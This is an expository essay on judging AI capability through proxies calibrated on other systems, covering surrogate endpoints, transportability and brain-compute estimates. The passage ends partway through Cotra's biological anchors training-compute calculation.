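# Measuring AI capability with proxies calibrated on other systems

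## How a proxy is calibrated on one system and applied to another

An AI system's capability is what it can do on the tasks of interest. Capability cannot be measured directly, and forecasters and regulators often have to judge systems that nobody outside a company has used, or that do not exist yet. They therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for capability. One common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Others are energy use, the error a model makes when it predicts text, and the score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

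A proxy has its own units, so it has to be calibrated by working out how much capability a given amount of it corresponds to. This requires a system for which both the proxy and the capability are known. For AI, this source system is often different from the target system being assessed. It may be a human retina, a national economy, an older family of models, or the people who once sat the same exam. Applying the source system's conversion to the target depends on the comparability assumption, which is that the proxy and capability are related in the same way in both systems.

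### A ratio, and three ways it fails

In the simplest case, we measure both the proxy and the outcome on system A, but only the proxy on system B. Suppose A has 10 units of the proxy and an outcome of 40, or 4 per unit, and B has 25 units of the proxy. Multiplying 25 by 4 gives an estimated outcome of 100 for B.

Outcomes rarely grow in strict proportion to a proxy, so a more general form is useful:

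C = k · P^a

C is the capability or other outcome, and P is the proxy. The factor k is an efficiency, the amount of outcome the system produces from the first unit of the proxy. The exponent a sets how fast the outcome grows as the proxy grows. When a = 1, the formula is the plain ratio. When a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the proxy brings a tenfold increase in the outcome. Taking logarithms gives log C = log k + a · log P, a straight line with slope a and intercept log k.

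Suppose analysts measure three models of family A, with proxy values of 1, 100 and 10,000, and find outcomes of 10, 100 and 1,000 problems solved per day. The formula fits exactly with k = 10 and a = 0.5. They then apply it to family B, for which they have only proxy values. The table compares their estimates with B's outcomes in three invented cases.

| B's proxy value | Estimate from A's formula | B's outcome if k = 20 | B's outcome if a = 0.75 | B's outcome if the curve levels off |
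|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 316 | 99.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 952 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 10,000,000 | 16,667 |

A difference in efficiency is the least serious of these problems, because the estimate is too low by the same factor of two in every row, and one measured outcome from B would be enough to correct them all. In AI, better training methods raise k over time. Researchers try to allow for this with effective compute, which is the amount of training compute an older reference method would have needed to match a model's result.

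A different exponent is harder to catch because the error grows with the proxy value. The estimate is exactly right at a proxy value of 1, so analysts who checked the formula on B's smallest model would find nothing wrong. But the estimate is about a third of the true value at 100 and a tenth at 10,000.

The last column comes from a curve that levels off at 20,000, C = 20,000 · √P / (2,000 + √P). For P between 1 and 10,000, the range the analysts observed on A, this curve stays within 5% of theirs, and ordinary measurement noise could hide the difference. At P = 100 million, the two differ sixfold. This can happen even if B is just like A. Both families may follow the levelling curve, in which case the mistake is extending the analysts' curve far beyond the data that support it.

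### When a good correlation misleads

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because clinical trials run into it constantly. A trial that counts deaths may need many patients and many years. Researchers would rather measure something quicker, such as tumour size or blood pressure, and they call it a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, found the prevailing definitions too loose, since some of them asked for little more than a correlation with the true endpoint. He proposed that a variable deserves the name only if a test for "no difference between the treatments" on the surrogate is also a valid test for "no difference" on the true endpoint. In symbols, his working criterion is

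λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the death rate at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once the surrogate's history is given, learning which treatment a patient received must add nothing to the prediction. The surrogate must also carry some information about the death rate in the first place.

So no variable is a surrogate in general. Prentice gives the example of blood-pressure readings, which may serve as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, because those affect the heart by another route. He also deliberately kept the criterion qualitative, so it can be used to conclude whether a treatment has an effect, but not how large the effect is.

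The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a well-correlated surrogate can mislead. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and the trial tested whether suppressing them saves lives. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a first phase in which doctors looked for a drug that worked on the beats in 2,309 patients. They found one for 1,727 patients, and only those patients were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. The main comparison therefore included only patients whose surrogate, the extra beats, had already responded to treatment.

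After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Non-fatal events such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so they would not have revealed the added risk either. The investigators could not explain the mechanism behind the extra deaths.

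The original correlation was real, but it came from patients who naturally had different numbers of extra beats, and the doctors wanted to know about patients whose extra beats a drug had removed. Under Prentice's criterion, the treated patients should have died at the lower rate that goes with fewer extra beats, but they died at a higher rate.

A stronger correlation would not have been a safeguard. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets require that a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predict its effect on the outcome. In a hypothetical trial, untreated patients survive for exactly as many years as their score on a blood test, and treated patients survive for five years fewer than their score. Score and survival are perfectly correlated within each group. If the treatment raises the average score by two points, it looks beneficial on the surrogate, but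 average survival falls by three years.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large study of heart-disease prevention, in which the intervention produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but evidently not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested this may be partly because lowering a risk factor takes years to bring its full benefit and may never make up for earlier damage. Two people with the same reading today can have different prospects because their earlier readings differed.

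### Comparability and why it is hard to test

Prentice's criterion concerns treatments within one trial, but a borrowed calibration adds a second population. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what that requires. Its method uses two samples. The experimental sample records each person's treatment W, short-term surrogates S and background characteristics X, but the long-term outcome Y has not happened yet. The observational sample records S, X and Y, but not treatment. Researchers use the observational sample to estimate how Y depends on S and X, then use that relation (the surrogate index) to predict the missing outcomes in the experiment. In the linear case without background variables, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each surrogate by a coefficient from the observational sample and adding the products, which is the same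 as the ratio method when there is only one surrogate.

Besides a properly assigned treatment, the method needs two assumptions. With G for the sample a person belongs to, and ⊥ meaning "is independent of", they are:

- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experimental sample. Among people with the same surrogates and background, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of outcomes.
- Comparability: G ⊥ Y | S, X. Among people with the same surrogates and background, the two samples have the same distribution of outcomes. In addition, every combination of S and X in the experimental sample must also occur in the observational one.

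If the target has a different k or a from the source, as in the earlier table, the independence required by the comparability assumption fails. If the target is far outside the source's range, the added overlap condition fails. Overlap is the only part of the assumption that an analyst can check from the proxy values alone. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates used comparability without stating it.

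Their example of a surrogacy failure comes from advertising. When advertisements are informative, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate probably reduces the error. The same reasoning applies to schools that teach to the test. For an AI system, the treatment corresponds to whatever raised the proxy. Surrogacy then means that a given benchmark score implies the same capability whether a developer reached it through general improvement or through practice on similar questions.

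Athey and colleagues prove that these independence assumptions, together with random or as-good-as-random treatment, have no testable implications in data of this kind. The table shows why, since an analyst who has only B's proxy value of 10,000 sees the same data whether B's true outcome is 1,000, 2,000 or 10,000. Collecting more data on A reduces the uncertainty about A's formula but does not help determine B's outcome. If the outcome can take any value, then without assuming comparability, the data cannot rule out any effect size.

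The assumptions can be tested once the missing outcomes are known, and Athey and colleagues did this with data from an old experiment. In the late 1980s, counties in California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a job-training programme called GAIN, and researchers followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside (5,445 participants) as the target and set its long-term outcomes aside. They used Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego (13,725 participants) as the source. The true effect in Riverside was a rise of 6.4 percentage points in the employment rate, averaged over the nine years. A surrogate index built from the first quarter-year gave an estimate of 1.1 points, and one built from the first six quarters gave 6.1. Assuming that the effect seen over those six quarters would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the programme's benefit faded.

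They then brought the hidden outcomes back and tested both assumptions. With six quarters of data surrogacy passed. Comparability did not: people in Riverside were employed 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap three standard errors from zero. So the estimate came out nearly right although one of its assumptions was false. Their formula for the bias helps to explain why:

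bias = average over the target of [μ_B(S, X) − μ_A(S, X)] · [ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)] / [ρ(X) · (1 − ρ(X))]

The first bracket is the gap between the expected outcome in the target (B) and in the source (A) for people with the same S and X. In the second, ρ(X) is the share of people with background X who received the treatment, and ρ(S, X) is that share among those who also have surrogates S. The second bracket averages zero, so a gap that is the same size for everyone cancels. Such a gap shifts the treated and control groups equally, and the effect is the difference between them. Much of Riverside's shortfall may have cancelled this way. People who estimate an AI system's capability usually want its level, not a difference between two groups, so they have no control group to cancel the gap.

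### Which differences between systems matter

A source and a target always differ in some respects, and many of the differences are harmless. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a method for telling which ones are not. They call a causal effect transportable if one can compute it for the target from experiments on the source plus mere observation of the target. In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and the question is what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the answer is a reweighted average:

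Pr*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Pr(y | do(x), z) · Pr*(z)

The asterisk marks New York, z is the age group, and do(x) means the experimenter sets the treatment. As an invented example, suppose the treatment helps 10 in 100 younger people and 30 in 100 older people. It would then help 20 in 100 people in a city split evenly between the two groups, and 25 in 100 in a city where three-quarters are older.

The second example replaces age with a proxy. Neither study recorded age, only language proficiency, which rises with age but does not itself affect the treatment or its result. New Yorkers are more proficient. If that is because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn languages sooner, the result carries over unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, and Pearl and Bareinboim conclude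 that transportability is a causal notion that cannot be determined from statistics alone. A benchmark score is like language proficiency because it correlates with an underlying ability but does not cause it.

Their remedy is to draw the assumed causes and effects as a diagram and add a marker, called a selection variable, to each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. Using fewer markers allows more information to be carried between the populations but requires more of these assumptions, and if every mechanism has a marker, no information can be carried over. They also describe how relations that once held can stop holding. When a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and the population in which doctors use the surrogate soon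 differs from the one in the trial.

Before the target's outcomes are known, an analyst can still gather indirect evidence about whether the source and target are comparable. The analyst can check whether the source data include proxy values like the target's. If an intermediate outcome is already available for the target, the analyst can also test whether the borrowed conversion predicts it correctly, as Athey and colleagues recommend. They also propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that new applications can draw on indices with a track record. Knowledge of mechanisms matters too, and Prentice thought it would typically be necessary even where data on both endpoints exist.

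If comparability cannot be established, one can ask how large a violation would change the conclusion. Employment in the GAIN data is a yes-or-no outcome, which limits the possible error in the conversion. Without assuming comparability, the six-quarter estimate of 6.1 points widens to a range from −7.6 to +19.4 points, which does not show whether the programme helped or harmed.

### Better, and how much better

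A proxy that carries over well may still support only certain kinds of statement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, so its numbers show only rank. His example is the hardness of minerals. The traditional Mohs scale records which materials can scratch which others. Measuring hardness on a ratio scale requires other methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

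Values on an interval scale can be rescaled only by a formula of the form x′ = ax + b, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are evenly spaced, and so are their Fahrenheit equivalents, 50, 68 and 86. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale. A ratio scale has a true zero and can be rescaled only by multiplying by a constant, as in converting inches to feet, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

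Stevens thought that most scales psychologists widely used were ordinal, and that averages computed on them were wrong to the extent that the steps were unequal. He did not want to forbid such averages, since they often led to useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his categories as a guide to choosing statistical methods. Here, the categories only need to show which statements about AI progress depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

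Training compute and the number of correct answers on a benchmark are both on ratio scales, but this does not show that capability is too. Inferring capability from such a number takes two steps. The first goes from the measurement to what the test measures, for instance from 60 correct answers to skill at questions of that type. The second goes from that skill to the capability of interest, such as being useful to a translation agency. A claim about rank only requires each step to hold as a tendency. If higher scorers tend to be more skilled, and more skilled systems tend to be more useful, a higher score is some evidence of greater usefulness. A claim about how much more useful one system is requires each step to preserve distances or ratios nearly exactly.

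If three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a benchmark, their usefulness could be 1, 2 and 10, or 1, 9 and 10, since both fit the ranking. The scores rise by 20 points each time, but progress speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second. The same problem applies to an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and to a time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete.

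In the formula C = k · P^a, the exponent a determines how much capability C rises with the proxy P. Doubling the proxy multiplies capability by 1.4 if a is 0.5 and by 4 if a is 2. Models within a single family rank in the same order either way, because capability rises with the proxy in both cases. Ranking models from different families also requires some comparability between the families, because k can differ. If a is 0.5 for both families, and k is 10 for family A and 20 for family B, an A model with a proxy value of 400 has a capability of 200, while a B model with a proxy value of only 225 has a capability of 300.

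## Estimating the brain's computing power from the retina, energy use and supercomputers

The human brain performs the tasks that people would like AI to match, so researchers have long asked how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work. They usually answer in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), but they cannot measure this figure directly because neurons do not execute lists of arithmetic instructions. Instead, they take a conversion from something easier to measure, such as the retina, a nerve fibre or a supercomputer, and apply it to the brain. The result is only a proxy for capability, since a fast enough computer also needs memory and the right software.

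The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre called an axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

### The retina as a sample of the brain

The best-known estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina as his source system because scientists understand it well and robot-vision programs do similar work. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output travels down a million fibres, each of which signals edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times per second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. This gives

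1,000,000 fibres × 10 signals per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which brings the total to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

In the formula C = k · P^a, the proxy P is the volume of nerve tissue, k is the retina's computing power per unit of volume, and a is 1. Moravec had only one source system, so he could not check the exponent and had to assume that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina.

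Neuron count would have been another reasonable proxy. The article gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, and scaling by that ratio of 1,000 gives 10¹² instructions per second. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and got 10¹³, but later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With the 1998 figures, scaling by volume implies that an average brain neuron performs 1,000 instructions per second and a retinal neuron 10. Larger neurons may well do more computing, but Moravec had no measurement showing that they do a hundred times more.

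Moravec tried to check the result against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Moravec had kept his older estimate of 10¹³ instructions per second, an efficiency of about a third would have fit equally well.

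In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reworked the retina estimate in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Carlsmith therefore added two newer figures from neural networks trained to predict the spikes of retinal cells. A 2019 network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per output cell, and a 2017 network by Batty and colleagues about 10⁸. For a million output cells, this means 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's 10⁹.

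The table multiplies each retina figure by four possible ratios of brain to retina, counting one of Moravec's instructions as one FLOP.

| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec's retina (10⁹) | 2019 network (10¹³) | 2017 network (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
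| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹–10²⁰ |

The estimate can vary by a factor of 100 depending on whether it is scaled by neurons, energy use or mass, and by a factor of 1,000 if synapses are also an option. It varies by a factor of 100,000 depending on which figure is used for the retina. Most of the spread therefore comes from the source system, the retina, even though the method assumes that scientists understand it.

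One reason the estimates differ is that Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job, while the two networks predict the spikes of individual cells, which may be much harder than the job requires. Carlsmith points out that an efficient image classifier can label ten photographs per second on about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The 2019 network uses twice that to predict how cells respond to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. The computation it needs per cell is also uncertain. The figure of 10⁷ FLOP/s assumes that one network can predict the output of 2,500 cells at once. A typical experiment covered only 5 to 15 cells, which gives about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell.

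The retina may also not be typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than other parts do, and it has fewer connections and feedback loops, which suggests that the rest of the brain may do more computing per cell. Moravec argued instead that evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average nerve tissue, because vision matters so much for survival. Anders Sandberg, who has also estimated the brain's computing needs, objects to scaling by volume because the tissues differ in structure, and prefers to scale by neuron count. Several retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to some form of scaling up from the retina.

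Starting from a different part of the brain would partly test whether the retina is typical. Carlsmith tried the visual cortex, using the image classifier as a stand-in for some of its work. He had to guess what share of the cortex's capacity goes to recognising images, and how much larger the classifier would have to be to match human performance. One set of guesses gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain and another gave 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He admits that he pulled one of the factors "out of thin air", and he compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. These estimates are too loose to show whether the retina is typical.

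### Dividing the brain's power by the energy of one operation

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the brain's power supply. His source system is a single nerve fibre of the kind that has a fatty insulating sheath. The sheath has a gap about every millimetre, and a spike jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges the fibre's membrane like a small capacitor, which the cell then has to recharge. With a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, the energy per jump is

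½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

The brain uses about 25 watts, which Merkle rounded down to 10 because much of the energy does not go to useful computation. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. Merkle expected the true number to be somewhat lower, since he had assumed small gaps and since uninsulated fibres use more energy.

To convert jumps into operations, he needed the distance between synapses, which textbooks did not normally give, so he estimated it from reaction times. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays the signal by about a millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses. It travels about 100 millimetres, which gives one synapse per millimetre and therefore one synapse operation per jump.

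This is the weakest step in the argument. Reaction times limit how many synapses a signal crosses in sequence. But an axon also branches to many neurons at once, and reaction times do not measure how closely synapses are spaced along those branches. If they were a tenth of a millimetre apart on average, the same 10 watts would power ten times as many synapse operations.

Carlsmith also divides the brain's power by the energy used per operation, but he uses the minimum that physics allows. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which is 3.5 million times Merkle's number of jumps. Carlsmith's higher wattage accounts for a factor of two, and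 the rest comes from counting bit erasures instead of jumps.

Landauer's principle limits how many bits can be erased with a given amount of energy, not how many FLOPs can be performed. In theory, a machine can do very complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits. A ceiling on FLOP/s therefore depends on assuming that one FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever useful step the brain takes with the energy of one erasure. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought this very likely, because the brain's known mechanisms use far more energy than the physical minimum. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT. Carlsmith finds it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but he does not consider the argument conclusive.

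### A ratio taken from eight supercomputers

Computers also have to move data between their parts, which can take more time or energy than the calculation itself. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) suggested that communication may be the brain's bottleneck too, and proposed measuring it in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the TEPS benchmark, a computer searches a large random network, and its score is the number of links it follows each second.

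A brain cannot run the benchmark, but it is a network in which neurons are the points and synapses are the links. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts traversed edges per second (TEPS) to FLOP/s using eight supercomputers, which have a median of 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP for each edge traversed. Applying this ratio to the brain's estimated TEPS gives 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The calculation assumes that brains and supercomputers have the same ratio of communication to computation, which AI Impacts says it has not investigated.

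Brains and supercomputers might balance calculation and communication somewhat similarly, because a good designer puts resources into both until neither limits the other, and evolution may have faced trade-offs like those of engineers. But the best balance depends on the task, and engineers do not always find it. The benchmark exists partly because supercomputers had become much better at calculating than at moving data. The eight machines had similar ratios, but this reflects only how engineers built supercomputers at that time. None of them resembles a brain, so the source data do not overlap with the target. In the benchmark's networks, each point has 32 links on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

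Ratios from computers also change over time. Moravec used one as a further check on his estimate. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and 100 trillion synapses storing a byte each would hold 100 million megabytes, which matched his estimate of 100 million MIPS. Carlsmith made a similar comparison with the V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. On his rough figures, it would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips to hold what the brain's synapses store. By Moravec's reasoning, the brain would then perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, thousands of times Moravec's estimate, largely because a modern chip has so little memory for its speed. Comparing communication instead gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, because the V100 moves data 10 to 300 times faster than the brain, according to estimates that Carlsmith had not checked.

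### Adding up the brain's parts

Carlsmith sorts the existing approaches into four methods: scaling up from a part of the brain, applying physical limits, comparing communication, and the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to imitate the brain's parts. He trusts the mechanistic method most. He starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes across synapses per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

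The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. The simplest neuron model he considers requires 100 FLOP/s, and a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, requires about a million. For 100 billion neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His best guess is that learning and signals that bypass ordinary synapses would not push the total beyond this range.

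Carlsmith estimates the brain's computing power from models of single neurons, assuming that 100 billion copies of an accurate enough model, connected correctly, would perform the brain's tasks. Neuroscientists don't yet know how accurate the model must be. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of one detailed simulated neuron. The network used 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which scales to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith gives this result limited weight, partly because a smaller network might be enough and performing the brain's tasks may not require predicting every spike so precisely. His own range also assumes that a computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If it had to update every synapse each millisecond, the estimate would start at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

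The range could also be far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the method to a V100, a chip whose speed is known. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times its real speed. The brain estimate would have the same flaw if single neurons and synapses are the wrong units to count. There is some reason to suspect this, because the activity of thousands of neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways.

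Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Carlsmith's appendix gives fuller probabilities for a narrower question, the minimum needed to run a model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role it plays in the brain:

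| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³–10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵–10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷–10²¹ | 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% |

These are rough personal judgements that kept changing until late in the project. His colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on the analysis to forecast when developers could afford to train such systems.

### How much the agreement is worth

Moravec's 10¹⁴ lies inside the range Merkle settled on, 10¹³ to 10¹⁶, and AI Impacts' range overlaps with both Merkle's and Carlsmith's. These methods share many of their inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Merkle supported his range partly with his own retina calculation, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴, and he noted that it agreed well with Moravec's. Both men multiplied the computation needed for simple image operations by the size of the brain relative to the retina.

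AI Impacts describes its TEPS figure as a relatively independent complement to estimates based on computation. That is fair for the retina estimates, but the TEPS figure and Carlsmith's mechanistic method both multiply the number of synapses by firing rates. If neurons fire ten times as often as both assume, both results are ten times too low. The two methods differ mainly in how they then convert spikes to FLOP. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, while the supercomputer ratio implies 530.

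Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 spikes per second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. This is 16 to 560 times as many spikes as AI Impacts counts. His figure still falls inside AI Impacts' range in FLOP/s, but only because he counted each spike as one operation, while AI Impacts counts it as 530.

Later writers may also take an earlier estimate as given. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, argues that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy efficiency. One of its arguments is that a graphics chip from 2021 performs about as many operations per second as informed estimates give for the brain, but uses far more power. Because this argument assumes those estimates, it cannot confirm them. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the conclusion, partly because the essay dismisses superconducting wires as impractical, although that is an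 engineering problem rather than a thermodynamic limit.

The expert opinions may also be linked. Carlsmith spoke to more than 30 experts but did not try to find a representative sample, and he suspects that those who agreed to talk leaned towards lower figures. Ranges this wide also overlap easily. The retina estimates alone run from 10¹² to 10²⁰, which covers Moravec's lowest answer and extends well beyond the top of Carlsmith's main range.

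Published estimates run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts. Some of that spread comes from uncertainty about the brain, but much of it arises because researchers were estimating different things. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² if the emulation includes the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ if it includes their chemistry. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. These results can all be correct. For example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes many spikes, and imitating those spikes would take many FLOP, but a computer needs only one FLOP to get the answer. Carlsmith concludes that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is not well defined until someone specifies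 what the computer has to reproduce.

An AI system's performance can show that one of these estimates is high enough, but not that it is too low. If a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s matched people at every task, that would prove 10¹⁵ is enough. A faster computer that fell short might only lack the right software. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach his 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, and by 2020 a V100, at about $10,000, performed roughly that many operations per second. His forecast of hardware speed held up fairly well, but its accuracy did not depend on whether he was right about the brain.

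## Forecasting AI from the brain: the biological anchors report

Estimates of the brain's speed concern the computation needed to run an AI system. Training a system takes much more, as Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving notes, so a forecast based on the brain has to estimate that as well. His colleague Ajeya Cotra did this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report that became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind a single model that could raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, from 3% a year to 30%.

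The forecast estimates how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and when that many FLOP would become affordable. When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

### From the brain's speed to a training run

Cotra's main calculation uses this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α

F is the model's speed and P is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K · P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, and H is the length of each example. Cotra measures F and H in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading.

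Cotra starts with an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumes that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, so F is 10¹⁶.

Cotra estimated the number of parameters, P, from existing neural networks. These typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected 0.1 to 10 such passes per second to match human speed. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which makes P about 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

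Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra modeled the number as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters. She used theory and experiments on existing networks to put K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8. With these values, doubling the parameters requires 74% more examples, and a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples.

H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second or less may be enough. For learning new skills as efficiently as people do, it could be months or years, because natural selection shaped that ability over whole generations. H was her largest source of uncertainty. She split its possible values into short (1 second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (9 hours to 32 years)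 horizons.

The middle of the medium range is about 9 hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, which gives

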